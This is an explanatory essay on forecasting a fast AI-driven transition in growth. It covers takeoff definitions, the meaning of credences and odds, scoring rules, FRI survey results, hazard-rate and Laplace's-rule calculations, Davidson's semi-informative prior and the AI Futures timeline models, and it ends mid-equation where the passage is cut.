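# Forecasting a Fast Technological Transition: Short Time Windows and Small Probabilities

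## What is forecast, and what a small probability means

A fast transition is a shift from ordinary to far faster growth in technology or economic output within about one to ten years. The world economy's ordinary growth now doubles output in something over twenty years, judging by the past doublings listed in *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on the long history of output. Most current forecasts of a fast transition concern artificial intelligence. Some forecasters put the chance of one within the next few years at 10%, others at 1% or 0.1%, and all of them have to choose a number long before anyone can check it.

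In *The Great Inflection*, a debate from the spring of 2023, economist Matt Clancy and research scientist Tamay Besiroglu disagreed about how likely "explosive growth" would be if AI could do most or all of the tasks people now do. Besiroglu defined explosive growth as growth at ten or more times the annual rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Income per head grew about 2% a year over the twentieth century, so the threshold is about 20% a year. Ten years at that rate would raise income per head about as much as ninety years at the old rate. Besiroglu put the probability at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, depending on his mood.

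Besiroglu's main reason was that people can add AI workers as fast as they can pay for chips, and that more workers produce more ideas, which raise everybody's output. Clancy answered that the tasks left to humans would limit how fast the economy could grow, and that American growth had stayed at about 2% a year through a century of automation. The question is still unsettled, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

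Besiroglu's 65%, however, is conditional on AI of this kind arriving. He thought it about 80% likely to arrive this century, which puts his chance of both the AI and explosive growth near 52%, with no date more specific than this century. Someone could agree with his 65% and still give explosive growth a 1% chance of starting within three years, because they doubt the AI will arrive by then. To compare two people's forecasts, we need to know which event each person means and by what date.

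### Three definitions of the event

The easiest definition to check uses a single year's output. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that FRI asked forecasters in 2022 whether, by 2100, inflation-adjusted world output would in some year exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, rapid growth during a recovery may not count. If a war cut output from 100 to 75 and it recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 27% and still failed the test. But one year above the threshold is enough, so this definition is much easier to meet than Besiroglu's decade at 20%.

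In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for distinguishing slow from fast takeoff, which Kokotajlo quotes in a short historical study for the group AI Impacts. Takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and "fast" if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The labels can mislead, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow case would pass the 15% test.

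Leaving aside recoveries from a collapse, the fast case is a subset of the 15% case, so a forecaster can't coherently give it a higher probability over the same window, and may give it a much lower one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of passing the 15% test, and that nine in ten of the futures that pass it would either show a four-year doubling first or never reach a one-year doubling. Their probability for the fast case is then 1%, ten times lower only because the fast case is defined more narrowly.

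Kokotajlo looked for precedents by searching for times when output doubled within some number of years without having first doubled within a period four times as long. He found one case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable second between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, for which records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. I would not rely heavily on estimates of Bronze Age output, but they suggest that Christiano's fast case is rare even among the major accelerations in growth.

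Steady technical progress can still produce a fast transition. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and points out that the AI-driven part may stay too small to notice until it is nearly large enough to take over. In an invented example, the ordinary part produces 100 units a year, while the AI part starts at 2 and grows tenfold every year, as it always has. Total output over three years is 102, 120 and then 300 units. Annual growth jumps from 18% to 150% with no four-year doubling beforehand, even though the AI part's growth rate has not changed.

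Metaculus, a website that pools users' predictions, poses Christiano's question in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018). In April 2025 the pooled answer of 221 forecasters was 57% for the four-year doubling coming first. A second Metaculus question, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), covers any four-year doubling before 2050, and in October 2025 the pooled answer of its 92 forecasters was 43%. The two numbers are inconsistent if both are forecasts up to 2050, because the chance that a four-year doubling comes first can't exceed the chance that one happens at all. They are consistent if people answering the older question assumed a one-year doubling would happen and judged only the order, or if they were looking past 2050. In either case, 100% minus 57% shouldn't be read as the chance of a fast transition.

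The same person can also give the two tests very different probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until an abrupt end. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling. If it does count, he gives the fast case a very high probability. He would presumably give the 15% test a low one, because someone must be alive to report the figure and he expects that nobody would be.

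The third definition, a century of technical progress in one year, does not depend on economic output. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander describes an AI that could, if people gave it control of laboratories and factories, take technology from a level typical of 2030 to one typical of 2130 in about a year. Because this definition concerns what an AI could do, it might be met inside one company without any visible effect on the national accounts.

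Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that the century-a-year AI will follow in under two years. Multiplying the two, as if they were independent, gives at least a 6% chance of such an AI by the end of 2029. (He thinks that AI improving itself could shorten both waits, in which case the product is too low.) But his median for the delay between AI that can do those jobs and AI that actually does half of them is ten years, and in his most likely scenario GDP doesn't take off until the late 2030s and early 2040s. He gives no probability for 15% growth by 2029, and his other answers are consistent with one well below 6%.

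Other forecasters expect a similar delay between AI's abilities and their effect on economic output. In January 2025, the 63 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) had a median forecast of four years from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the range of human abilities, to the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. The middle half of their combined distribution for that year ran from two years before AGI to fifteen years after.

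*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to suppose a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI researchers compress years of work into months or even days. Even so, the economists forecast American growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050. That is a central estimate, and someone who gives it may still assign a few percent probability to 15% growth, but it shows that a person can be confident the technology will arrive without expecting it to transform economic growth. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) considered an event even earlier in the causal chain, a more than threefold speed-up of AI progress itself.

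Each definition also needs a time window, because a 1% chance over the next year and a 1% chance over the next ten years are very different claims. The hazard rate relates the two. It is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet.

### Credence and odds

A fast transition will either happen in a given window or not, and we can't repeat the same decade many times to count how often it does. The probability a forecaster states is therefore a credence, meaning how strongly they believe the transition will happen. One way to measure it is to offer them a choice between two tickets for the same prize. The first wins if the transition happens in the window, and the second wins if a ball drawn blind from a bag of 1,000 is red. The forecaster's credence is the share of red balls at which they have no preference between the tickets. A credence of 1% corresponds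 to ten red balls in the bag, and a credence of 0.1% corresponds to one.

Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

$$o = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 1% is 1 to 99, and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.9 of a percentage point but multiplies the odds by about ten. The same increase near the middle of the scale, from 50% to 50.9%, multiplies the odds by less than 1.04.

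Which measure matters depends on how the forecast is used. Someone planning only for the most likely future would make the same plans whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%. But if a precaution is sure to prevent a billion-dollar loss, a person who cares only about average losses should be willing to spend up to ten million dollars on it at 1%, and up to one million at 0.1%.

Odds are also the natural scale for evidence, because evidence multiplies them. An observation ten times as probable if a transition is coming as if it is not raises a credence of 0.1% to about 1%, and a credence of 50% to about 91%. Clancy's 10–20% and Besiroglu's 65% differ by a factor of between 7 and 17 in odds. Two people at 1% and 0.1% disagree about as much, even though their credences are less than one percentage point apart.

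### Calibration and two scores

A single outcome can hardly show that a credence was wrong. If a person says 5% and the event happens, they may have judged badly or been unlucky. A long record is better evidence. Forecasters are calibrated when the events they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time, or roughly ten times out of 200. If thirty of the 200 happen, their 5% estimates were too low.

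Calibration alone asks for little. Imagine 100 events of which ten happen. Anna says 10% for every one of them. Ben says 50% for twenty, ten of which happen, and 0% for the other eighty, none of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated, and Ben plainly knows more. The Brier score picks this up. For a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $x$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, it is

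$$B = (p - x)^2,$$

and lower is better. Anna scores 0.81 on each of the ten events that happen and 0.01 on each of the other ninety, for an average of 0.09. Ben scores 0.25 on twenty events and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.05.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$L = \begin{cases} \ln p & \text{if the event happens} \\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

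The log score is never above zero, and nearer to zero is better. Anna averages −0.325 and Ben −0.139, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize misplaced certainty, which matters a great deal for rare events. If one of the eighty events Ben called "impossible" had happened, his average Brier score would have risen by only 0.01, but his log score would have fallen to minus infinity.

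Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true credence is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Not every sensible-looking rule has the property. Under a rule that charged the plain distance between $p$ and $x$, a forecaster who believed 10% would expect to lose 0.18 by saying so and only 0.10 by saying zero. Anyone using that rule would be paying people to round small probabilities down to nothing.

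### The XPT and LEAP

Much of the evidence on what forecasters believe about fast transitions comes from two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on mostly short-range questions, and 89 were experts, many of them in fields relevant to existential risk. They worked in teams through four stages, and FRI designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament had 172 questions, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The near-term questions covered topics such as renewable energy,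 nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Others, including the 15% growth question, reached as far as 2100. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and surveys its panel in repeated waves, which are planned to continue through 2028. It started with more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI-industry staff and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters are called that because they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The first three waves covered the pace of AI progress, AI in scientific discovery, and adoption and social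 effects. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* lists robotics, the economy, security and AI research among the later subjects. The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included questions about when a scenario of rapid AI progress might arrive.

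## From a yearly chance to a ten-year chance

Forecasts often cover one window when somebody needs another. A survey may ask about 2039, while a government setting its next budget wants the chance for next year. The simplest way to convert between windows is to assume that the hazard rate, $h$, is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without a transition is then $1-h$, the chance of getting through ten is $(1-h)^{10}$, and the chance of a transition within ten years is

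$$P_{10} = 1-(1-h)^{10}.$$

Multiplying the yearly chance by ten is quicker, and for small hazards it is nearly right.

| Yearly hazard | Multiplied by ten | Exact ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.996% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 65.1% |

Multiplying the yearly chance by ten always overstates the ten-year chance, because it counts the full chance for year two even if the transition already happened in year one. For yearly chances up to about 2%, the excess is less than a tenth of the exact answer, which hardly matters when forecasters differ by factors of ten. At 10% a year, the shortcut wrongly makes the transition certain.

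The formula also converts a ten-year chance into a yearly one. A 10% chance over ten years corresponds to a constant hazard of 1.05% a year, so someone who says 10% for the decade and someone who says 1% for next year may agree almost exactly.

### When the hazard is unknown

Few people are sure of the hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is either 10% a year or 0.1% a year, considers the two equally likely, and is sure that whichever it is stays fixed. Their chance for the first year is the average, 5.05%. It is tempting to put 5.05% into the formula above, which gives about 40% for the decade. But the correct figure is the average of the two ten-year chances:

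$$\tfrac12\left(1-0.9^{10}\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-0.999^{10}\right) = \tfrac12(65.1\%)+\tfrac12(1.0\%) \approx 33\%.$$

A count of 2,000 equally likely worlds, 1,000 with each hazard, explains the missing seven points. In the first year the transition happens in 100 of the high-hazard worlds and one of the low-hazard worlds, or 5.05% of the total. After ten years without a transition, about 349 high-hazard worlds and 990 low-hazard worlds remain. The forecaster is now probably in a low-hazard world, and the chance of a transition in the following year has dropped to about 2.7%. Compounding 5.05% overstates the ten-year chance because it keeps the same mixture of worlds every year, even though each year without a transition makes a low-hazard world more likely.

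The hazard in each world stayed the same, but the forecaster's yearly estimate fell as they learned which kind of world they were probably in. Anyone unsure about a fixed hazard should expect their yearly estimate to fall in this way as long as the event doesn't happen.

The error from compounding the average hazard depends on the higher of the two hazards. With yearly hazards of 1% and 0.1%, compounding the average gives a ten-year chance of 5.4%, while the correct calculation gives 5.3%. The difference is small because ten years without the event are weak evidence against a 1% hazard, since they would occur about 90% of the time under that hazard.

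### Laplace's rule

Considering only two candidate hazards is arbitrary. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered every possible value. He asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of some number of days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially gave equal weight to every value of that chance from 0 to 1.

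The same method works for a transition that has never happened. Let $p$ be the unknown chance per year. A world with chance $p$ gets through $n$ years without the event with probability $(1-p)^n$, so after $n$ such years the weight on each value of $p$ is proportional to $(1-p)^n$. Scaled so that the weights add up to one, this is $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The chance of another $m$ years without the event is then

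$$\int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^{n}(1-p)^{m}\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

and the chance that it happens within those $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}, \qquad \text{which for } m=1 \text{ is } \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/72 (1.4%) chance of AGI in the next year and a 10/81 (12.3%) chance in the next ten. It also gives even odds that AGI will not arrive in the next 71 years. In general, if something has not happened in $n$ years, the rule gives it about an even chance of not happening in the next $n$.

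With $n=0$, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, in the first decade. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objects that people in 1956 already had good reason to doubt that such an ambitious project would succeed in a year. The rule leaves that reason out, so its estimates stay too high for as long as the initial 50% still affects them. Davidson's shorter *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, and gets a 50% chance of collapse in its first year.

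The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and gets a one in three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48%, for the same period. They have the same evidence but started with different beliefs, because Laplace’s rule gives the first trial a 50% chance, and that trial lasts ten years for Ada and one year for Byron.

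Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to keep cutting the observed period into finer pieces. If $T$ years have passed without the event and each is cut into $k$ trials, the chance of the event in the next $t$ years is

$$\frac{kt}{kT+kt+1} \longrightarrow \frac{t}{T+t} \quad \text{as } k \to \infty.$$

The result no longer depends on the unit of time. After 70 years without AGI, this version gives a probability of 1/71, or 1.4%, for the next year and 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten. After that many years, the length of a trial has little effect even under Laplace's original rule, which gives 11.1% for the next ten years if a trial is a decade and 12.5% if it is a month. It made far more difference in 1956, when the original rule would have given an 83% chance of success in the first ten years with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

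The new formula still assumes that the event is possible and gives little weight to very low hazards. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The formula also needs a start date. Someone might choose 2000, arguing that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then and that earlier failures are weak evidence. This gives $T=26$ and raises the chance for the next decade from 12.5% to 28%.

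### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the parts he considers arbitrary. He asks what someone should have believed at the end of 2020 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a starting probability that uses some background knowledge and leaves other evidence to be added later.

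The first of his four inputs is the *first-trial probability*, the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. The second is the number of *virtual successes*, which controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The name comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule: $1/(n+2)$ is the share of successes among $n$ real failures plus one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the first-trial probability is $1/k$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, then after $n$ failures the chance on the next trial is

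$$\frac{1}{k+n/v}.$$

The other two inputs are the date from which to count failures and the definition of a trial.

Davidson chooses a first-trial probability by looking at four groups of comparable cases. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. The eleven achievements he lists took a median of 75 years to complete. But this list leaves out projects that failed, and his cautious estimate from this group is a 25% chance of success within a century, or a first-trial probability of about 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare, which suggests a value below 1/130. He gets another upper limit, about 1/100, from the transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build now. He supposes there are ten of these and expects, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. The last group, notable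 mathematical conjectures, has the best data but is, in Davidson's view, the least relevant. About 1 in 170 of these conjectures are solved in any given year of work.

He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He calls all four arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

For virtual successes he asks what a sensible reaction to failure would be. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 a year and then sees 50 years of failure. With 0.1 virtual successes their estimate drops to 1/600, which seems an overreaction to a fairly unsurprising run. With ten virtual successes it barely moves, to 1/105. Davidson prefers one, which takes it to 1/150. With this choice the chance of success in the next $m$ trials is $m/(k+n+m-1)$. Counting each calendar year since 1956 as a trial and bringing the calculation up to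 2026 gives:

| First-trial probability | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.93% |

Seventy years of failure do little to settle the disagreement between the last three rows. A forecaster who started at 1/1,000 has moved only to 1/1,070, because seventy years without success is weak evidence to someone who already expected to wait centuries. Most of the gap between 0.1% and 0.6% a year already existed in 1956.

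When the first-trial probability is low, the choice among modern starting dates makes little difference. At 1/1,000, Davidson gets 1.5% for AGI by 2036 whether he starts in 1945, 1956 or 2000. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the figure to 0.2% even with a first-trial probability of 1/50. But this calculation counts a Bronze Age year the same as a twentieth-century year. When Davidson weights each year by the amount of technological progress in it, the seven millennia before 1956 count for only 139 modern years, and his central first-trial probability gives 3.1%, compared with 4.2% when he starts in 1956.

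His choice of trial makes a larger difference. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, and 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. The last estimate is higher partly because he gives half the weight in this case to a later start. Davidson expected both the number of AI researchers and computing power to grow quickly, so each year up to 2036 would contain more trials than if he counted by calendar year.

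To combine these versions, he starts with weights chosen by intuition, putting 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight toward the versions under which the absence of AGI up to 2020 was most likely, as the forecaster with two possible hazards did after a quiet decade. This produces his central estimate of 8% for AGI by the end of 2036. Other inputs that he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

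The reweighting can have odd effects, such as leaving someone who was more pessimistic about AGI in 1956 more optimistic about it in 2020. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The rule gives only a 1 in 65 chance of 64 straight failures, so by 2020 they should be 94% sure that AGI is impossible, and their chance of AGI by 2036 is about 1%. If they had started with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of one half, the failures would have surprised them much less. They would be 29% sure that AGI is impossible, and their chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6%.

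One objection to the approach is that a "first trial" has no clear meaning. Nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 ran an experiment that might have produced AGI that year, and philosophers had been trying to describe reasoning with symbols since about 1650. It is hard to hold a considered belief about the first trial's chance of success if nobody can identify which event it was.

Davidson has a partial answer. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to even odds of success within 299 trials. So instead of estimating the first-trial probability directly, a forecaster can ask the more familiar question of how long an effort of this kind usually takes. Davidson also argues that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a spread of beliefs about the total effort needed, and that the results don't depend on AI research being a series of independent attempts. This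 helps more with the meaning of "trial" than with the starting date. The forecaster still has to decide when the effort began, and the decision matters when the first-trial probability is high. At 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12% counting from 1956 and 19% counting from 2000.

A different problem, raised in a comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that later attempts should be more likely to succeed than earlier ones because technology improves. Davidson had tested a version of this in his report, using models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models the yearly chance begins very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades it is within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model. This is because the step-by-step models contain no information about how many steps remain, so the next step could be the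 last.

The most serious limitation is that the prior leaves out what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. By 2026 it could easily make them too low. In the calendar-year version with his central inputs, the chance for the next year was 1/364 at the end of 2020 and is 1/370 now. It fell slightly because six more years passed without AGI, and it would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress in that time.

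### Reading a hazard off a survey

Survey respondents can use all the evidence the prior leaves out. In the eighth wave of LEAP, FRI asked for the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the likely year if they do. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

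The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Given that it happens, the experts put 25% on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly 20% by 2039. If the hazard is constant over the thirteen years from 2026, it is

$$h = 1-(1-0.20)^{1/13} \approx 1.7\%\text{ a year},$$

which implies about 16% over ten years. The same calculation works for the later dates:

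| Period | Chance of AGI by the end of the period | Average hazard within it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2039–2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2050–2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2065–2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

These numbers are approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, one expert might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 10% chance of arriving by 2039, which makes an overall chance of 8% by 2039. A second might answer 50% and 25%, which makes 12.5%, and a third 95% and 60%, which makes 57%. The median answers to the two questions would be 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%, but the median of the three overall chances would be 12.5%. Getting the right figure requires multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median.

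Assuming a constant hazard causes a larger error, mostly in the one-year figure. If the chance by 2039 stays at 20% but the hazard starts low and rises by the same amount each year, the hazard is about 0.25% in the first year and about 3.1% in the thirteenth. The ten-year chance falls only from 16% to 13%, but the one-year chance falls to a seventh of its earlier value. A survey estimate for a date thirteen years away therefore constrains the ten-year chance much more tightly than the one-year chance.

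The experts' answers suggest that the hazard rises somewhat over time, since its average is higher after 2039 than before. If the medians represent what the panel believes, 1.7% is probably too high for the first year, because it would be strange for the hazard to stay flat until 2039 and then jump.

There are signs that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. The same survey asked about the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In April 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI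 experts had underestimated that progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These figures imply a hazard of 7% to 10% a year, depending on whether "by" means the start or the end of each year, which is at least four times the LEAP figure. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, because Metaculus uses its own four conditions and doesn't require a panel of experts to agree that AGI exists. The Metaculus forecast has also moved a great deal. In 2020 its median was 50 years away, and in the year before February 2026 its 25% and 50% dates both shifted later by two years.

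Neither survey gives a one-year chance directly, and assuming a constant hazard is a poor way to estimate one if people expect AGI to become more likely as research advances. For a better estimate, a forecaster needs some view of what must happen before AGI arrives and how fast it is happening. Models of AI progress are meant to provide that view.

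## Building the probability from a model of the transition

Most models of a fast transition split it into three parts: when AI reaches some triggering capability, how fast AI improves after that, and how soon the economy changes in response. Each part has its own evidence. Tests of current AI systems bear on the arrival date, for example, while the spread of personal computers bears on how soon the economy responds. If $A$ means that the capability arrives early enough, $S$ that progress afterwards is fast, and $D$ that the economy follows quickly, then

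$$P(A,S,D) = P(A)\times P(S\mid A)\times P(D\mid A,S).$$

The bar means "given", so the second term is the chance of fast progress given that the capability arrived early. People more often estimate the chance of fast progress in general, which can be very different.

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which he calls AGI, will exist by 2027. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields less than a year after AGI. If the two are independent, there is about a 6% chance (25% × 25%) that both happen, in which case the smarter AI would exist by the end of 2028.

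The two steps may not be independent, because AI's ability to speed up AI research could shorten both waits. If so, seeing AGI arrive in 2027 should raise the estimated chance of the next step. Suppose this ability has a 25% chance of being strong, and each step has a 55% chance if it is strong and a 15% chance if it is weak. Each step still has a 25% chance overall, but the chance of both is now $0.25\times0.55^2+0.75\times0.15^2$, or about 9%.

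The correlation could also be negative. Alexander expects the world to run short of computing power around 2028, which might slow the next step just after an early AGI. Every row of this table keeps his two 25% figures:

| Chance of a fast next step if AGI comes by 2027 | Chance of a fast next step if AGI comes later | Chance of AGI by 2027 and a fast next step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2.5% |
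| 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 13% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% |

For the economy, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI. Multiplying all three figures gives 1.6%. This is probably too low, because he also thinks a very capable AI could organise its own adoption by doing the IT work and training the staff. If AI beyond the top human experts raised the chance of three-year diffusion from 25% to 60%, the product would be 3.8%, even if the first two steps were independent. Splitting an event into many stages, and giving each a probability that ignores the earlier stages, can make almost anything look unlikely.

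### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replaces these separate guesses with a simulation of AI research in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that power.

The simulation starts from today's effective compute and its growth rate. The modellers choose a level of effective compute at which AI could do all of an AI company's coding, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. In the December 2025 version, they chose this level by extending METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete and guessing what length would be enough. Over the simulated years, companies add chips and staff, and AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up research and brings the milestone forward. Any slowdown in the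 supply of chips or staff delays it.

After coding is automated, the pace of progress depends mostly on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, the company no longer needs people for AI research. Progress then keeps accelerating if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise the acceleration fades, and further large gains come only with more computing power.

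Each run of the simulation gives only one history, so to get probabilities the modellers run it many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges they consider plausible. If a tenth of the runs reach a milestone by some date, the model's probability of reaching it by then is 10%. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, 26% of runs went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year. He raised this to 30% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

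Lifland made a larger change to the arrival date. The model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but his own was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of its arrival from 2062 to 2085. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027. Multiplying this by his 30% gives a 3% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 followed by superintelligence within a year, again if the two are independent.

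AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. It defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added company revenue and coding "uplift" as ways of setting the threshold. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. He put the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, so the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

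In this calculation, the doubling time matters more than today's uplift. If the uplift is now only 1.2, the wait grows from 21 months to 33. If instead the doubling time is ten months, the wait doubles to 42. Starting from an uplift of 2, the milestone would arrive within a year only if the doubling time were under three months. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, taken at face value, imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Brendan Halstead correct this to about three and a half, because one recent model was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and they suspect that staff overestimate how much AI helps them. The chance of a very early arrival therefore depends heavily on how much to trust these surveys.

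All of these August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast for the actual world also has to account for the chance that governments or companies slow it down.

### A model with fewer inputs

The trend in task lengths is harder to extend because each doubling may take more or less effort than the last. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model. He finds that the parameter for this change in difficulty could by itself move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks "time horizon", METR's name for the task length AI can handle, is too poorly defined to settle how the difficulty changes.

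Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and two main equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\sigma\big(v(\ln CS-\ln E)\big).$$

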